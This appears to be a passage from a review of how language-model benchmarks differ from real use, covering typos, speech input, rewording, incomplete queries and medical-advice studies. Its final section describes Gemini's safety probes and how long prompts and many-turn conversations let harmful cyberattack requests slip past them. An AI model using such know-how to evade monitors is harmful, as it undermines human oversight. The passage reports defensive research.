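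Further pre-training on newer unlabelled text did little to restore performance. When Luu and colleagues gave the 2015 model further pre-training on tweets from 2020, its score on 2020 tweets rose from 48.4 to 50.8, still far below 78.0. On a task about terms in scientific abstracts, further pre-training on papers from 2010–2016 raised the score of a model fine-tuned on pre-2000 papers from 57.2 to 66.8. But pre-training on the old papers raised it to 66.4, so nearly all the gain came from pre-training on scientific text rather than from the text being recent.

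Shifts between people can matter as much as shifts between years. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with naturally occurring shifts. In its Amazon dataset, the shifted test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews.

### Typing, speech and translation

People usually put questions to a model through an interface that can introduce errors into the text. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) studied three such interfaces, a keyboard, a speech recogniser and a translation system, using 1,190 SQuAD questions. For each interface, they made one version of the questions with simulated errors and one with more natural errors. They left the passages unchanged.

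For the natural versions, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed, three people read them aloud to Google's speech recogniser, and Google's translation system turned professional translations of the questions back into English. For the simulated versions, a program replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, a synthetic voice read the questions to the recogniser, and a translation model translated the English questions into German and back. The table gives F1 scores for two of the four models tested.

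| Question as the model receives it | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Typed, simulated | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| Typed by people | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Spoken, simulated | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Spoken by people | 67.1 | 73.6 |
| Translated from German, simulated | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Translated from German, human translations | 80.0 | 82.1 |

The simulation produced too many typing errors and too few speech recognition errors. It corrupted 23.9% of the words in the typed questions, compared with 7.4% when people typed them. The recogniser got 16.6% of the words wrong for the synthetic voice and 30.7% for real speakers. The simulated versions still ranked the models correctly, with all four models in the same order on all six noisy sets. RoBERTa beat BERT on each set, although the two were level on the original questions. Four models provide only weak evidence, but here a synthetic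 test would have helped a developer choose a model and misled them about how well it would work.

The interface made these edits to familiar items, so they belong with Wikipedia's revisions among natural changes to old items. Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly as text but wrongly after speech recognition, and in 28% of them the recogniser had made the question meaningless. Those items would be faulty in a perturbation test of BERT, but to someone talking to a voice assistant they are failures, so a test that filters them out overstates how well the whole system works. Other losses were more avoidable. Removing only the punctuation, which speech recognisers tend to omit, lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points.

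Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested newer models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on simulated errors only. Accuracy barely changed until typos affected about 12% of words, then fell steeply. People who retyped questions for NoiseQA made typos in a smaller share of words. The comparison is rough, because the threshold comes from two small models on three benchmarks, but it suggests that ordinary typos are a minor problem for current systems.

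Hu and colleagues also found that speech lowered accuracy more than typing errors did. When a language model rewrote GSM8K questions as a person might say them, accuracy fell by 5.7 points, compared with 4.2 for neighbouring-key typos. Deleting the "ums" recovered nothing, so the loss came from the changed structure of the question. Compressing the question, as some dictation tools do, lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, partly because it sometimes changed the question's meaning. On multiple-choice questions, the difference between speech and typing disappeared. Letting a model reason for longer recovered nearly all the loss from typos but none of the loss from conversational speech.

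They also ran the unedited questions twice and found that 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

### Misspelling, rewording and leaving things out

Direct counts of typos in real prompts are scarce. *PromptSet* (2024) estimates that about one in eight prompts written into code contains a typo. A hand check had shown that most of the errors flagged by its spelling checker were false alarms. Programmers probably write prompts in code more carefully than people write chat messages. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a natural misspelling. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), some use language learners' errors and others use errors from scanned documents. The same survey reports that people on social media repeat their own mistakes and abbreviate words consistently. Programs that pick letters at random don't reproduce these patterns.

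Rewording is much better documented. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat by purpose. First requests made up 27.07% and later new requests 40.40%. Another 26.51% retried an earlier request with some feedback to the model, and 4.77% retried without feedback, so nearly a third of messages were retries. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* traces how people repeatedly revise a single story prompt, and for this reason recommends that benchmarks include variations of their prompts. On this evidence, edited versions of one request are an ordinary part of use. Unlike a synonym attack, these edits are meant to get a better answer.

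Users also leave out information that models need. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, analysed 369,837 queries and found that models made up answers more often when a query was underspecified or had deeply nested clauses, and less often when its purpose was clear. This is a correlation, and harder questions may take more clauses to ask. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) tests this problem with about 1,800 tasks. Some, such as a piece of code with no explanation, can't be answered sensibly unless the model asks for more information.

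### Benchmark questions that pass through a person

Researchers can measure how all this affects a benchmark score by giving people the benchmark's questions. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid online workers to answer 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Workers could put the question to the chatbot however they liked and earned a bonus for each correct answer. For comparison, each model answered each question 50 times on its own.

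MMLU is usually scored by asking the model for a single letter. Accuracy measured this way differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by 21 percentage points on average, and letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. Across questions, the correlation between the model's own accuracy and that of its users was about 0.45, whereas random variation alone would have left it at 0.88 or higher. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when the models were tested alone, but 9 points higher when people used them, or 5 if people had first tried the question themselves.

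In a study by Chang and colleagues, only 34% of conversations looked like the benchmark, with a user who copied the question almost exactly, got an answer and submitted it. The study also examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer although GPT-4o always got the question right on its own. In 64% of these, GPT-4o never gave the user the correct answer. In 69%, the user's first real prompt was not a close copy of the question. Often it was a related question that left out something essential, such as part of a maths problem. With the weaker model, Llama, users did worse than the model alone on 39% of the questions and better on 44%.

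The usual paraphrase test would not detect this shift, even though the shift looks like an edit of familiar items. The test requires every version to keep the original meaning, which excludes the incomplete questions that caused the problems here. A new dataset of complete, well-formed questions would also leave them out.

### Members of the public and medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) reports a higher-stakes experiment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

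The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses. The table gives percentages across the three models.

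| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7 | 57.3 |

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

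The transcripts show that information was lost at two points, the first being when users described the case to the model. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% when the models were given the full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message described only part of the case. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

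The second loss occurred when users chose from the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than chance. The scoring somewhat widened the gap between the models' suggestions and the users' answers, because a list counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and a shorter list has fewer chances to do so.

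An ordinary benchmark did not predict the problem either. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to their users' scores on the matching scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. MedQA's questions are unedited and were not written to test language models, so they have the naturalness that the argument for dataset shift relies on. But each question includes all the information needed to answer it, along with a list of possible answers.

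The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Current models have far more medical knowledge, and some may be better at getting patients to describe their symptoms. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users, and their data are not enough to tell.

### Simulated users

Having a language model play the user is a cheaper alternative to such experiments, but the resulting conversations are synthetic in much the same sense as machine-generated typos. In the medical study, simulated patients did better than real ones. Their results were also too uniform, with either every attempt right or every attempt wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success only weakly predicted real people's success at choosing an action, and did not predict real people's success at naming conditions.

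Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, explain part of the difference. They compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation, whereas GPT-4o-mini in the role of a user wrote 418 to 524. The simulated users also made fewer grammatical mistakes in most cases, volunteered more about themselves and praised the chatbot more. A chatbot tested on them has an easier job than it will have with real people. (The real conversations came from WildChat and a similar collection, so they carry the same skew.)

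Fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations makes its results match those of real users more closely. On held-out ChatBench questions, the simulator's accuracy with GPT-4o before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.41 with that of real users, lower than the 0.49 from asking GPT-4o the question directly. Fine-tuning on real users' messages raised the correlation to 0.63. With Llama it rose from 0.39 to 0.65, but asking Llama directly already gave 0.61.

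### Long inputs and many turns

Google DeepMind found that test data differed from real use when it built monitors for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained the probes mainly on short prompts, but people can send Gemini up to about a million tokens at once.

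The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, so the other tokens in a long prompt can outweigh a harmful request. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is (500 − 400) / 500 = +0.2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −0.99, and the probe misses it. In the experiments, this probe missed 13.7% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 10.0% in short prompts and 87.9% in long ones.

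Training on long inputs fixed the second probe but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues therefore redesigned the probe to average over windows of ten tokens and take the highest average. Trained without any long inputs, the new probe missed 3.0% of the harmful requests in long inputs and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless ones.

The shift to longer inputs came from production, but the researchers tested it synthetically, by surrounding short requests with computer code until the inputs were nearly as long as Gemini allows. Because the requests stayed the same, the researchers could see that length was the problem, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses. Real long inputs are more varied than short requests inside unrelated code, so error rates in use may differ.

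Although its training data included many-turn conversations, the same probe missed 26.3% of the harmful ones, compared with 8.6% of harmful short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, missed 13.5% of the harmful many-turn conversations. The problem extends beyond monitors, since *ShareChat* (2025) cites work showing that even leading models become less reliable as a user refines an instruction over several turns. Kramár and colleagues generated their many-turn conversations with a language model, so the test may share the faults of simulated users.
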